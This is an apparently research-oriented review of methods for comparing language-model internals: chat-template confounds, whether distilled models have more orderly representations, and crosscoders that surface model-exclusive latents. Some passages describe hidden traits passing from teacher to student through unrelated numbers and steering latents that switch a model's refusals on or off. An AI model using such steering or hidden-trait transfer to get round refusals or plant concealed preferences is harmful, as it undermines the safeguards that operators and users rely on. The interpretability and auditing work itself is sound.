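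Some studies have run base models with a chat template anyway. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) used three pairs of base and instruct models. Qwen3-8B-Base comes with the same template as Qwen3-8B, and for the other two pairs the study applied the instruct model's template to both models. Base models do not produce the token that ends a turn, so their responses run on to the length limit. To avoid this, the study ran each model once on the formatted prompt and compared the scores for two possible next tokens, without generating any text.

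A researcher could collect activations in the same way, since any input produces them, but the results may be hard to interpret. In this study, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model that produced gibberish for Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, showed no preference for or against text marked with the template's own special token. A model that could interpret the token but gave it no weight would get the same result as one that could not interpret it.

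### Three substitutes

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest a better comparison, which they did not run. The base model would be given a few example questions and answers in a format that matches the instruct model's. Some templates make this easy. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists five, and the one for DeepSeek-7B-Chat consists of the ordinary words "User:" and "Assistant:" with line breaks, which any base model can process. The instruct model would need to be given the same examples. Their content can become a confound. If every example is a polite answer about geography, the activations will partly reflect politeness and geography. Using several different sets of examples would show how much this matters.

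The second substitute is to give both models the same plain prompts, as in C − A. This changes only the weights, but it puts the instruct model in a situation its later training did not prepare it for. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, ran sixteen models without templates on short openings such as "Actually,", and 6.8% of the outputs got stuck repeating a phrase. The share was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models, so dropping the template may disrupt one family more than another. Short answers to specific questions would probably be affected less, because the outputs in this study had no set topic and could run to 4,096 tokens.

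A third option is to give both models the same passage, wrap it in a chat template for only one of them, and keep only the activations on the passage. The template can still influence these activations, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues found that in Qwen3.8-27B the influence of a role label hardly faded over a whole message.

Template tokens that come after the passage don't cause this problem, because in Llama, Qwen and similar models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows that the prompts for Qwen3's two modes contain the same user text at the same positions, and that turning thinking off adds an empty thinking block after it. The activations on the user's text are therefore the same in both modes.

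### Templates also differ from each other

Comparing two instruct models, each in its own template, introduces further differences. In the table, the information on the first three models comes from *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026). The information on the last two, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, comes from *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

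| Model | How the template marks a turn | System message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | special tokens on both sides of the role name, another at the end | possible |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | a special token before the role name, another at the end | possible |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | its own start and end tokens | not possible |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | special tokens on both sides of the role name, another at the end | none by default |
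| Dream-7B-Instruct | a special token before the role name, another at the end | "You are a helpful assistant." by default |

Dream's chat template adds an instruction to be helpful and LLaDA's does not, so a researcher who sends both models the same question may unknowingly give them different prompts. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* gave Llama and Qwen a system message asking for safe and honest answers, but gave Gemma none because its template has no place for one. A difference between Gemma and the other two could therefore come from those instructions. Researchers could avoid this problem by omitting the system message for all three models or by putting the same instructions in the user's turn.

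Researchers also have to decide which tokens to read. Many studies represent the whole prompt by the activation on a single token, such as the last token of the user's message or the special token that ends the turn. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) reads the final token of the formatted prompt, which for Qwen3 is the line break after the empty thinking block. In a template without such a block, the final token belongs to the header that opens the assistant's turn, so the same rule selects tokens with different functions under different templates. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) instead collects activations over the assistant's whole response. This avoids relying on one token, but any differences in what the models write will then affect the comparison.

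The contents of the thinking block can change how sparse a model's activations look. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the same mathematics problems in two modes, one in which the model wrote out its reasoning and one in which they kept the thinking block empty. Among the 20 most active latents in each mode, the average activation was about 9.0 with reasoning and 11.7 without, and the maximum was about 75 with reasoning and 60 without. Cheng and colleagues describe the pattern with reasoning as sparse and the pattern without it as diffuse. The weights were identical in both modes, but if the figures had come from two different models, a reader might have attributed the difference to training.

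The measurement may also have contributed to the contrast. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each mode, using 108 million tokens for one and 65 million for the other, and different batch sizes. Both SAEs ended up with 20 active latents per token, so "sparse" and "diffuse" describe how strongly the leading latents were active rather than how many were active at once. Training one SAE on equal amounts of text from both modes would show how much of the contrast remains.

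Format can also distort a claim about internals by changing which answers count as correct. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, re-examined a system that chooses which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. They found that the system improved accuracy by repairing badly formatted answers, and that one fixed choice of layers for every question did better. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the system's first choice for all six models was to run the layers as normal. A base model may similarly be able to answer a question but fail to put the answer where the grading software looks for it.

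### Safety behaviour at template tokens

Discarding template tokens would be a mistake if a model's safety behaviour depends on them. Leong, Yin and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety mechanisms in aligned models "tend to be anchored in the template region", a phrase from the title of their paper, which *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) cites.

Li and colleagues studied how models recognise their own messages. When they replaced the part of the activations that distinguished the assistant's version of a message from the user's, the models stopped identifying the message as their own. Making this change at different positions showed that the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models used the information mainly at the tokens that close the message. These tokens carry no content of their own, but they can gather information from the whole message because they come after it. A model could also judge whether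 a request is harmful at its closing tokens, but this experiment did not test that.

If safety behaviour depends on the template tokens, a comparison on plain text would leave out part of what makes the instruct model refuse. Tokenizer-alignment methods that skip special tokens would leave it out too. A researcher could test for this dependence by fitting separate refusal probes on the request and on the template tokens after it, then changing the activations at each place to see which change affects the model's answer.

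### With or without the template

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend leaving out chat templates when comparing models from different families. They consider this fairer because instruct and base models then receive prompts in the same way. They gave 600 prompts to each of 305 models, turned the responses into vectors with a text-embedding model, and compressed each model's vectors into a single short one. A classifier used these compressed vectors to predict whether two models were related, for example because one was a fine-tuned version of the other. Leaving out templates raised its accuracy with three different embedding models, from 0.919 to 0.930, from 0.932 to 0.958, and from 0.934 to 0.945.

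The gains are very small. The study tested the classifier on a fifth of its 166 pairs of models, so one pair changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points. All three gains are smaller than that, and smaller than the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were about 5 points. The study also used only the models' responses, not their internals. It therefore gives little reason to think that dropping templates makes a comparison of internals fairer.

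Kwon and Zou have a different reason for dropping chat templates. They asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also compared it to mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Templates can therefore hide differences between models as well as create them.

If a model claims to have experiences when prompted with plain text but almost never does in its chat template, chatbot users will almost never see those claims.

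The right format depends on which of the three kinds of claim a study makes. A study that makes a claim about deployed systems should use each model's own template and settings. One that makes a causal claim about instruction tuning should use the same format for both models. Because the effect of the weights may depend on the format, it should use plain text first and then a shared format that the base model can follow. A study that makes a claim about two particular checkpoints can use either approach, as long as it states the format as part of the claim.

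Suppose Qwen3-8B scores 0.05 higher than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on autointerpretability when each model uses its own template, but the two score the same on plain text. A company choosing which of the two to monitor could still use the result if its product keeps the same templates and settings. However, the result would not support the claim that distillation gave Qwen more orderly weights. If Qwen led by the same amount in both formats, the templates would be unlikely to explain the difference.

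## Do distilled models have more orderly internals?

If Qwen3-8B kept its lead over Llama in every format, the next question would be whether distillation caused it. Answering that requires comparing Qwen3-8B with a second Qwen that started from the same weights and trained on the same amount of text, but without a teacher. Researchers have mostly compared distilled models with their teachers or base models instead. They found large changes, but no good evidence that having a teacher makes a model's internals more orderly.

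### Three ways to distil a model

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher wrote. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes six students made this way. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1, going through the data two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

A student can also learn from the teacher's output probabilities. After "The capital of Peru is", the teacher's text contains only "Lima", but its probabilities also show that "Cusco" is a better guess than "banana". Developers often soften the probabilities with a temperature T:

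p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the model's raw score for token i. If two tokens score 4 and 1, the first is 20 times as likely at T = 1 but only 4.5 times as likely at T = 2, so the student learns more about the alternatives. Training then reduces the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Matching probabilities normally requires a shared vocabulary, but a student can learn from text written by a teacher with any tokenizer.

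A shallower student can start with copies of some of the teacher's layers. The six-layer DistilGPT-2 began with every other layer of the 12-layer GPT-2, then trained on ordinary text and on GPT-2's probabilities. If such a student resembles its teacher, some of the resemblance may come from the copied weights rather than the later training.

### Are larger students better organised?

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, make the most direct claim that distillation can make a model's internals more orderly. They compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with base models of the same sizes. They suggest that larger distilled models have more structured representations.

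Their measure tests whether a relation between words is the same step everywhere in activation space. They took pairs of single-token words with the same relation, such as a country and its capital, and read the activations halfway through the model. They then reduced each activation to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions that vary most. For two pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), the parallelogram loss is

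loss = ‖E_a − E_b − E_c + E_d‖ / √(‖E_a‖² + ‖E_b‖² + ‖E_c‖² + ‖E_d‖²)

where E_a is the reduced activation for word a. The loss is zero when the step from a to b equals the step from c to d.

At 1.5B, the base model generally had lower losses than the distilled model. The distilled models did better as size increased, and at 14B the distilled model had lower losses than the base model on every relation tested. Repeating the analysis with 2, 5 and 10 dimensions gave similar results. The paper shows these results as curves, without summary numbers or significance tests.

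The loss also depends on how far the four points are from the origin. For example, if a model with two-dimensional activations has France at (2, 1), Paris at (2, 3), Peru at (5, 1) and Lima at (6, 3), Lima is one unit away from completing the parallelogram and the loss is 0.11. Moving all four points together so that their average is at (0, 0) leaves the shape unchanged but raises the loss to 0.24. PCA normally subtracts an average first, but if that average covers many kinds of words, whatever place names have in common will still keep them away from the origin. A distilled model could therefore get a lower loss by representing place names as more distinct from other words, even if the step from country to capital were no more regular.

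Baek and Tegmark also trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on each pair of models. They scored each latent with a version of the relative decoder norm, where 1 means the latent is exclusive to the distilled model. The average score was highest for the 14B pair, which they take as a sign that larger students may have more features of their own. But the crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can make latents falsely appear exclusive to one model, and larger activations in the distilled model would also raise the average.

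The crosscoders found directions that affect behaviour. Adding one of them made a distilled model repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?", and adding another made a model solve a number puzzle with much less hesitation. It is less clear that these directions matter only after distillation. Baek and Tegmark removed latents whose directions were longer in the distilled model, and found that the scores of words such as "Wait" fell in that model but hardly changed in the base model. Removing such a latent subtracts a longer vector from the distilled model, so part of the difference comes from the test itself. They could have checked this by also removing latents whose directions were longer in the base model. The crosscoders also covered only one layer of each model, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes another crosscoder study of reasoning models that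 was limited to selected layers.

### Which base models did they compare?

The students did not all start from the same kind of model. *DeepSeek-R1* lists their ancestors and initial learning rates:

| Student | Ancestor | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00010 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00008 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00007 |

The two smaller students come from models specialised in mathematics, and the 14B student comes from a general one. Baek and Tegmark name the three students but never name the base models they compared them with, so there are at least two possibilities:

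| Base models compared | Difference at 1.5B and 7B | Difference at 14B |
|---|---|---|
| The true ancestors | distillation of a mathematics model | distillation of a general model |
| General Qwen2.5 models at every size | mathematics training and distillation | distillation |

If the comparison used the distilled models' true ancestors, the trend from 1.5B to 14B could reflect the change of ancestor as much as the change of size. If it used general models throughout, the 1.5B distilled model may have done badly because its mathematics training had weakened relations such as country and capital. That could explain why the result reversed at 1.5B, but it would not explain why the distilled model did better at 14B.

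These ancestors are easy to get wrong. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists the 14B student's ancestor as "Qwen2.5-Math-14B", and *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) describes the 7B student as a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. A researcher could settle much of the question without training anything, by measuring the parallelogram loss for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7B student on the same words.

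Baek and Tegmark also say that better structure leads to better distillation performance. The students' scores on a mathematics competition rise with size, from 28.9% to 55.5% to 69.7%. But with only three students, anything else that grows with size would also correlate with those scores.

Even if each student were compared with the model it was trained from, the comparison would combine the effect of learning from a teacher with the effect of training on a large amount of new text. Perhaps 800,000 good worked solutions from any source would have had the same effect. There is no model trained on an equal amount of text without a teacher to compare against. There is also only one student of each size, so it is unclear how much the loss would vary between training runs.

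DeepSeek came closer to a controlled comparison by using two copies of Qwen2.5-32B. It fine-tuned one on text from R1 and trained the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on the same competition, and the reinforcement-learning copy scored 47.0%. The copies had the same architecture and tokenizer but different amounts of training. The reinforcement-learning copy trained for over 10,000 steps with 512 attempted answers each, or more than 5 million answers. That copy isn't on DeepSeek's list of released models, so outside researchers can't compare the internals.

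### A student with half the layers

DistilGPT-2 avoids the uncertainty about ancestry because its teacher and its ancestor are both GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the two models on 1,000 short stories using CKA, the similarity score from 0 to 1. The score for the student's last layer depended on which teacher layer it was compared with. It was 0.31 for the layer with the same number, which is only halfway through GPT-2, and 0.79 for GPT-2's last layer.

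Faumi and Sumanathilaka then tested two circuits that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2. One handles sentences such as "After Anna and Tom reached the park, Tom handed a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2 is systematically wrong. They suggest that it may favour whichever name appears more often, but they did not test this. In GPT-2, certain heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and no head in DistilGPT-2 did this.

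The other circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the last two digits should be greater than 32. DistilGPT-2 gave valid endings a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for GPT-2. Head 1 of layer 9 is an important part of this circuit in GPT-2. In DistilGPT-2, head 1 of layer 4 has almost the same attention pattern, with a correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student actively remapped the mechanism to an earlier layer. They propose that circuits survive distillation if they fit into the student's depth and collapse otherwise.

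A simpler explanation for the move is that the student began with a copy of the head. DistilGPT-2 started with every other GPT-2 layer, and both heads are number 1 of the 12 in their layer. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) matched seven heads between the same two models, and four kept their number. For example, head 4 of layer 4 became head 4 of layer 2, and head 11 of layer 7 became head 11 of layer 3. Fewer than one of the seven would be expected to keep its number by chance. If the layers were copied in this pattern, distillation kept the head in place and didn't move it. The same copying could account for much of the 0.79 similarity between the last layers. Running both tests on DistilGPT-2 after the copying but before any training would show how much the training contributed.

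Faumi and Sumanathilaka also used SAEs, but theirs had been trained on GPT-2. Both models have activations with 768 entries, so the GPT-2 SAEs run on DistilGPT-2 unmodified. At the student's last layer, the SAE trained on the same-numbered GPT-2 layer had a reconstruction error 34.9 times as large as on GPT-2 itself. An SAE trained on the teacher can only show how closely the student resembles the teacher, so this error is not evidence that distillation made the student's internals messy. Such an SAE will also miss any features that only the student has, as Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge. Finding out how orderly DistilGPT-2 is would require SAEs trained on DistilGPT-2.

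### Smaller circuits that depend on fewer parts

Haskins and Adams studied how the same two models continue a count hidden in other words, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." DistilGPT-2 used a much smaller circuit than GPT-2, so its internals look cleaner by that measure, but it relied more on each part. The table shows how much performance fell when Haskins and Adams disabled the main head for each function. They measured performance by the margin by which the model scored the right number above a wrong one. The last two columns convert their percentages into points of that margin.

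| Function of the head | GPT-2, fall | DistilGPT-2, fall | GPT-2, points | DistilGPT-2, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moves them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Computes the next number | 35% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

GPT-2's normal margin was 6.11 and DistilGPT-2's was 3.75, so a drop of the same size is a larger percentage for the student. The student depends on these heads 1.7 to 2.6 times as much as the teacher when the drop is measured as a percentage, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much when it is measured in points.

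Haskins and Adams also disabled each head and MLP in turn, in this pair and two others: BERT with its student DistilBERT, and Llama-3.1-8B with a 4-billion-parameter student from the Minitron family. The average fall was larger for the student in every pair, by a factor of 4.0 for GPT-2, 2.7 for BERT and 2.6 for Llama. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so it has half as many heads and MLPs. Dividing the same total effect among half as many parts would double the average, which accounts for much of the difference.

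The remaining differences could still come from the students' smaller size. Haskins and Adams attribute the fragility to fewer parameters, which leave less room for backup heads. A six-layer model trained without a teacher might have an equally small and fragile circuit. To test this for DistilGPT-2, a researcher could copy the same six layers and train them on the same text without GPT-2's probabilities.

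The two studies also disagree about the heads that copy the right name. Haskins and Adams found a loose match in the student's last layer, with a similar attention pattern but much weaker attention to the right name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that none of the teacher heads' preference for the right name survived in the most similar student heads, even where the attention patterns were alike. Both studies found that DistilGPT-2 fails the task, so they may differ mainly in what they count as a match.

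In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment on whether a student adopts its teacher's mechanism. They trained copies of the same Llama 3 models in several ways with the same 8B teacher. One task was to keep track of which object is in which box. They also tested each model with every attention head disabled except those they had identified as the circuit for this task, to see how much of the ability lay in those heads.

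| 3B student | Whole model | Circuit heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Trained on the teacher's answers | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Also trained to match the teacher's circuit heads | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Also trained to match randomly assigned heads | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Ordinary distillation raised the whole model's accuracy by six points but the circuit's by only one, so most of the improvement came from outside the circuit. It made no difference whether the student learned from answers or probabilities. Matching the right heads improved both scores, but matching arbitrary heads in the random control did harm. Training updated only the circuit heads in the last two students and every weight in the two above them, but a student trained on only the circuit heads without matching them scored 0.77. The experiment shows that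 a student can learn its teacher's answers without much change in the circuit, where a researcher would expect to find that learning. It doesn't show that any of the students became more orderly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A teacher can also pass on traits that don't appear in its text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts the original finding by Cloud and colleagues. A teacher with a strong preference for one animal generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers acquired the preference. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and their theory explained why similar weights would help. Their results suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary.

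Tang and colleagues tested this on small Pythia and OLMo models. They measured how much more probable the animal became for students trained on numbers from the model with the preference. They also trained control students, using the same settings, on numbers from the same model without the preference. The table shows the share of runs that ended above every control and the median rise among those runs, in percentage points.

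| What teacher and student share | Pythia, share of runs | Pythia, median rise | OLMo, share of runs | OLMo, median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Order of the data (Pythia) or the dataset (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row, so it does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them made a large difference in Pythia but no visible difference in OLMo. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, the preference transferred in all these conditions, and sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. How much a student inherits from unrelated text therefore depends on the models and the kind of distillation.

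The team also found that some released Pythia models had the same starting weights, although they were supposed to have different ones, so the team had to train two new models to make the comparison. As with DeepSeek's students, the public description of a model's origin was not reliable enough for a causal test.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They found that transfer was strongest with matrices of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained every weight. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained every weight of Pythia-160M. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depends on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about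 favourite animals when given the same prompt, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

These findings affect how to test whether a model's internals are orderly, though none of them measures orderliness directly. A student may pick up more from a teacher that shares its ancestry than from an unrelated one, so a result from one pairing might not apply to the other. Nief and colleagues also found that the random seed used to generate the teacher's text mattered much more than the seed used in training. Training five students on one set of text could therefore make a result look more stable than it is.

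### A matched comparison

A researcher could test whether distillation makes a model's internals more orderly by training several copies of the same checkpoint on the same questions and the same number of tokens, varying only the source of the answers.

| Copy trained on | What comparing it with the copy trained on the teacher's answers would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | the effect of the additional training as a whole |
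| Human answers | whether a teacher's answers do more than other good answers |
| The starting checkpoint's own answers | whether the answers have to come from another model |
| The teacher's answers and its probabilities | what the probabilities add |

Training every copy on the same questions can conflict with training every copy on the same number of tokens. If the teacher's solutions average 4,000 tokens and human solutions 400, matching the tokens would require ten times as many human solutions or ten times as many passes over them. The researcher could cut the teacher's solutions down to their main steps, or run the experiment once with matched questions and once with matched tokens to see whether the result holds. The starting checkpoint will solve mostly the easy questions, so if the researcher keeps only its correct answers, every copy has to train on that easier set.

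Each kind of training needs several sets of generated or sampled answers, and more than one training run on each set. The researcher would then measure all the resulting models on the same text, using the same template and SAEs trained separately on each model. This is practical with small models. Tang and colleagues trained roughly 6,000 Pythia students just for the case where teacher and student were the same model.

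Suppose the average parallelogram loss is 0.60 for the starting checkpoint, 0.52 after training on human answers and 0.50 after training on the teacher's. If we compared the distilled model only with the starting checkpoint, we would attribute the whole improvement of 0.10 to distillation, even though training on human answers gives an improvement of 0.08. If repeated runs on human answers also differed from each other by 0.03, the remaining 0.02 would not be evidence that using the teacher's answers had any effect.

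## Finding real differences between models with no common ancestor

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B never shared a checkpoint, so researchers comparing them have no common ancestor to subtract. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a crosscoder for such cases, to find "unknown unknowns", behaviours that nobody has thought to test for, in new models whose architectures often differ from those of earlier ones. They applied it to Llama and Qwen, and then to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B.

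For each pair of models, they aligned the tokens by matching windows of text, then collected 100 million pairs of activations from around the middle of the two models, half on web text and half on chats.

### Reserving latents for each model

A standard crosscoder favours latents that help to reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into three partitions before training starts. In the main Llama–Qwen comparison, the 131,072 latents were divided like this:

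| Partition | Share of the dictionary | Latents | Model it reads and reconstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-exclusive | 5% | about 6,550 | Llama |
| Qwen-exclusive | 5% | about 6,550 | Qwen |
| Shared | 90% | about 118,000 | both |

Each training step then works as follows:

1. The encoder gives every latent a strength. An exclusive latent reads only its own model's activation, while a shared latent combines the two.
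2. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents, an average of 200 for each pair of activations.
3. The decoder rebuilds Llama's activation from the Llama-exclusive and shared latents, and Qwen's from the Qwen-exclusive and shared latents.
4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to reduce the loss.

With A for Llama and B for Qwen, the loss is

‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + 0.03 L_aux

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term takes latents that no longer activate and trains them to reconstruct what the other latents missed, which brings many of them back into use.

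The gradient determines how training changes each latent. A Llama-exclusive latent gets no gradient from Qwen's error, which removes the bias toward shared concepts. In the Llama partition, learning a shared concept reduces only Llama's error, so training favors any Llama-only concept that reduces that error more.

But even if the Llama partition has captured everything that only Llama has, learning a concept that both models share would still reduce Llama's error, and nothing in the loss prevents the partition from learning it. If the shared partition has missed that concept, the Qwen partition may learn it too, and the concept will then appear on both lists of differences.

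### A test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tried the DFC on artificial activations, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each model had 51 concepts of its own (2.5%) and shared the rest. To imitate a difference in architecture, they passed the second model's concepts through a random linear map and added a constant shift. They counted a concept as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

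Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the version by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that designates some latents as shared. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

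The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some of its "exclusive" latents matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for a safety audit, since missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many latents someone has to check. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, 9,262 exclusive latents were active and had descriptions that passed the paper's interpretability test, far too many to examine by hand.

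### Scoring exclusivity by steering

Real models come with no list of exclusive concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. It doesn't use the crosscoder's own alignment of the two models:

1. Train a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same text.
2. Use the map to translate a latent's direction from its own model into the other model.
3. Steer each model with its version of the direction, at strengths from 0 to 10, while it answers open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
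4. Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means highly exclusive.

They scored only latents that had an understandable effect in their own model. They did not apply this filter to the translated direction, so a failed translation looks the same as an exclusive latent. One Llama latent made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its text broke down, and the latent scored 5. It is hard to believe that Qwen has no representation of floating islands, so the map probably failed to translate this latent.

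Such failures have two likely causes. Training fits the map to reduce the average error over ordinary text, so the map can translate a direction poorly if that direction matters in only a few passages. The published formula also adds the map's constant offset to each translated direction. If the code does the same, that is a mistake, because steering is a change to the activations and the offset shouldn't apply to changes, just as you add 32 to convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit but not to convert a rise in temperature. With the offset included, every translated direction would push Qwen partly the same way. Qwen did drift into "the user is the user" for two unrelated latents, the one about floating islands and one about legal time limits, although ordinary breakdown under strong steering could also explain that.

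Shared latents can be used to check the map, because the crosscoder has already learned a direction for them in each model. A researcher could steer Qwen with the crosscoder's Qwen direction and then with the translated one. If only the first produced the expected effect, the problem would be in the map, and the share of such failures would suggest how many scores of 5 to expect from bad translation alone.

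The score is more trustworthy for comparing two crosscoders, since both scores depend on the same map. Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 latents from each partition of the DFC. From a standard crosscoder, they took the 500 latents that looked most exclusive to each model by decoder length. More of the DFC's exclusive latents scored 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's scored 1. The two score distributions were nearly identical for shared latents. This is reasonable evidence that the DFC's exclusive latents are harder to translate than the standard crosscoder's, but it doesn't show how many of the DFC's are truly exclusive.

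### What the comparisons found

The best-supported finding is a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about the significance of June 4th, 1989. Steering against the latent made it describe the protests and the military crackdown, while steering towards it made it defend the government's actions as a way to maintain stability. Ratings over 30 prompts on sensitive topics showed the same pattern, and Qwen's answers remained coherent. Steering Llama towards a latent for American exceptionalism made it assert American superiority. When steered strongly, it answered a request to describe Italy by praising the United States.

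Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC with three partition sizes, using three random seeds for the largest. Their text says that two of three runs found American exceptionalism in one place and four of five in another. Both are right, because the larger total includes the smaller partitions. The appendix gives the full record:

| Latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% | All DFC runs |
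|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | no | no | yes | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | no | no | no | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | no | no | no | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Five other political topics, each | no | no | no | 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

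These counts depend on a loose definition of when two latents are the same. One run's "Communist Party alignment" latent responds to Chinese human rights issues and dissent, while another's responds to authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. The counts include the 3% run's latent for persuasive rhetoric about American politics and achievements as an American exceptionalism latent, but exclude the standard crosscoder's latent for partisan American politics. Because all the runs compared the same two models, a stricter test would check whether the latents are active on the same passages.

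The direction of the findings is more convincing than the counts. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no Llama-exclusive latent for Chinese government narratives and no Qwen-exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. A latent for Communist Party alignment landed in Qwen's exclusive partition in all five DFC runs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it were equally likely to land in either model's. But a measurement artifact could also recur in every run, for example if Llama's tokenizer splits Chinese names more than Qwen's does.

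In the other pair of models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent they had not expected, which controls GPT-OSS's refusals over copyright. Earlier research had led them to expect the political latents. Steering towards the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and steering against it made the model attempt a Taylor Swift song, with invented lyrics. Someone who thought to ask both models for song lyrics would also have found the difference.

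They also found a latent for Communist Party alignment in the DeepSeek model. Since that model is built on Qwen3-8B, this is weaker confirmation than the same result from an unrelated Chinese model. A GPT-OSS latent for being ChatGPT is less persuasive, because the model's text reliably mentioned ChatGPT only after it had started to break down.

### Most exclusive latents are ordinary

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the latents in the exclusive partitions capture no meaningful difference in behaviour. A random sample of those with the maximum exclusivity score includes latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years, dowries and the Django web framework in Qwen. They recommend using the DFC to screen for possible differences, which researchers then have to verify by other means.

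To choose latents for closer study, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag descriptions that suggested harmful content or behaviour. Claude flagged 251 Qwen-exclusive latents and 351 Llama-exclusive ones. The higher count for Llama does not show that it has more safety machinery, because many of the topics appear on both lists, including hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The two models also refused in similar ways when tested on such content. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour differently, but they also treat the duplicates as possible false positives. The loss would produce such duplicates whenever the exclusive partitions have spare capacity.

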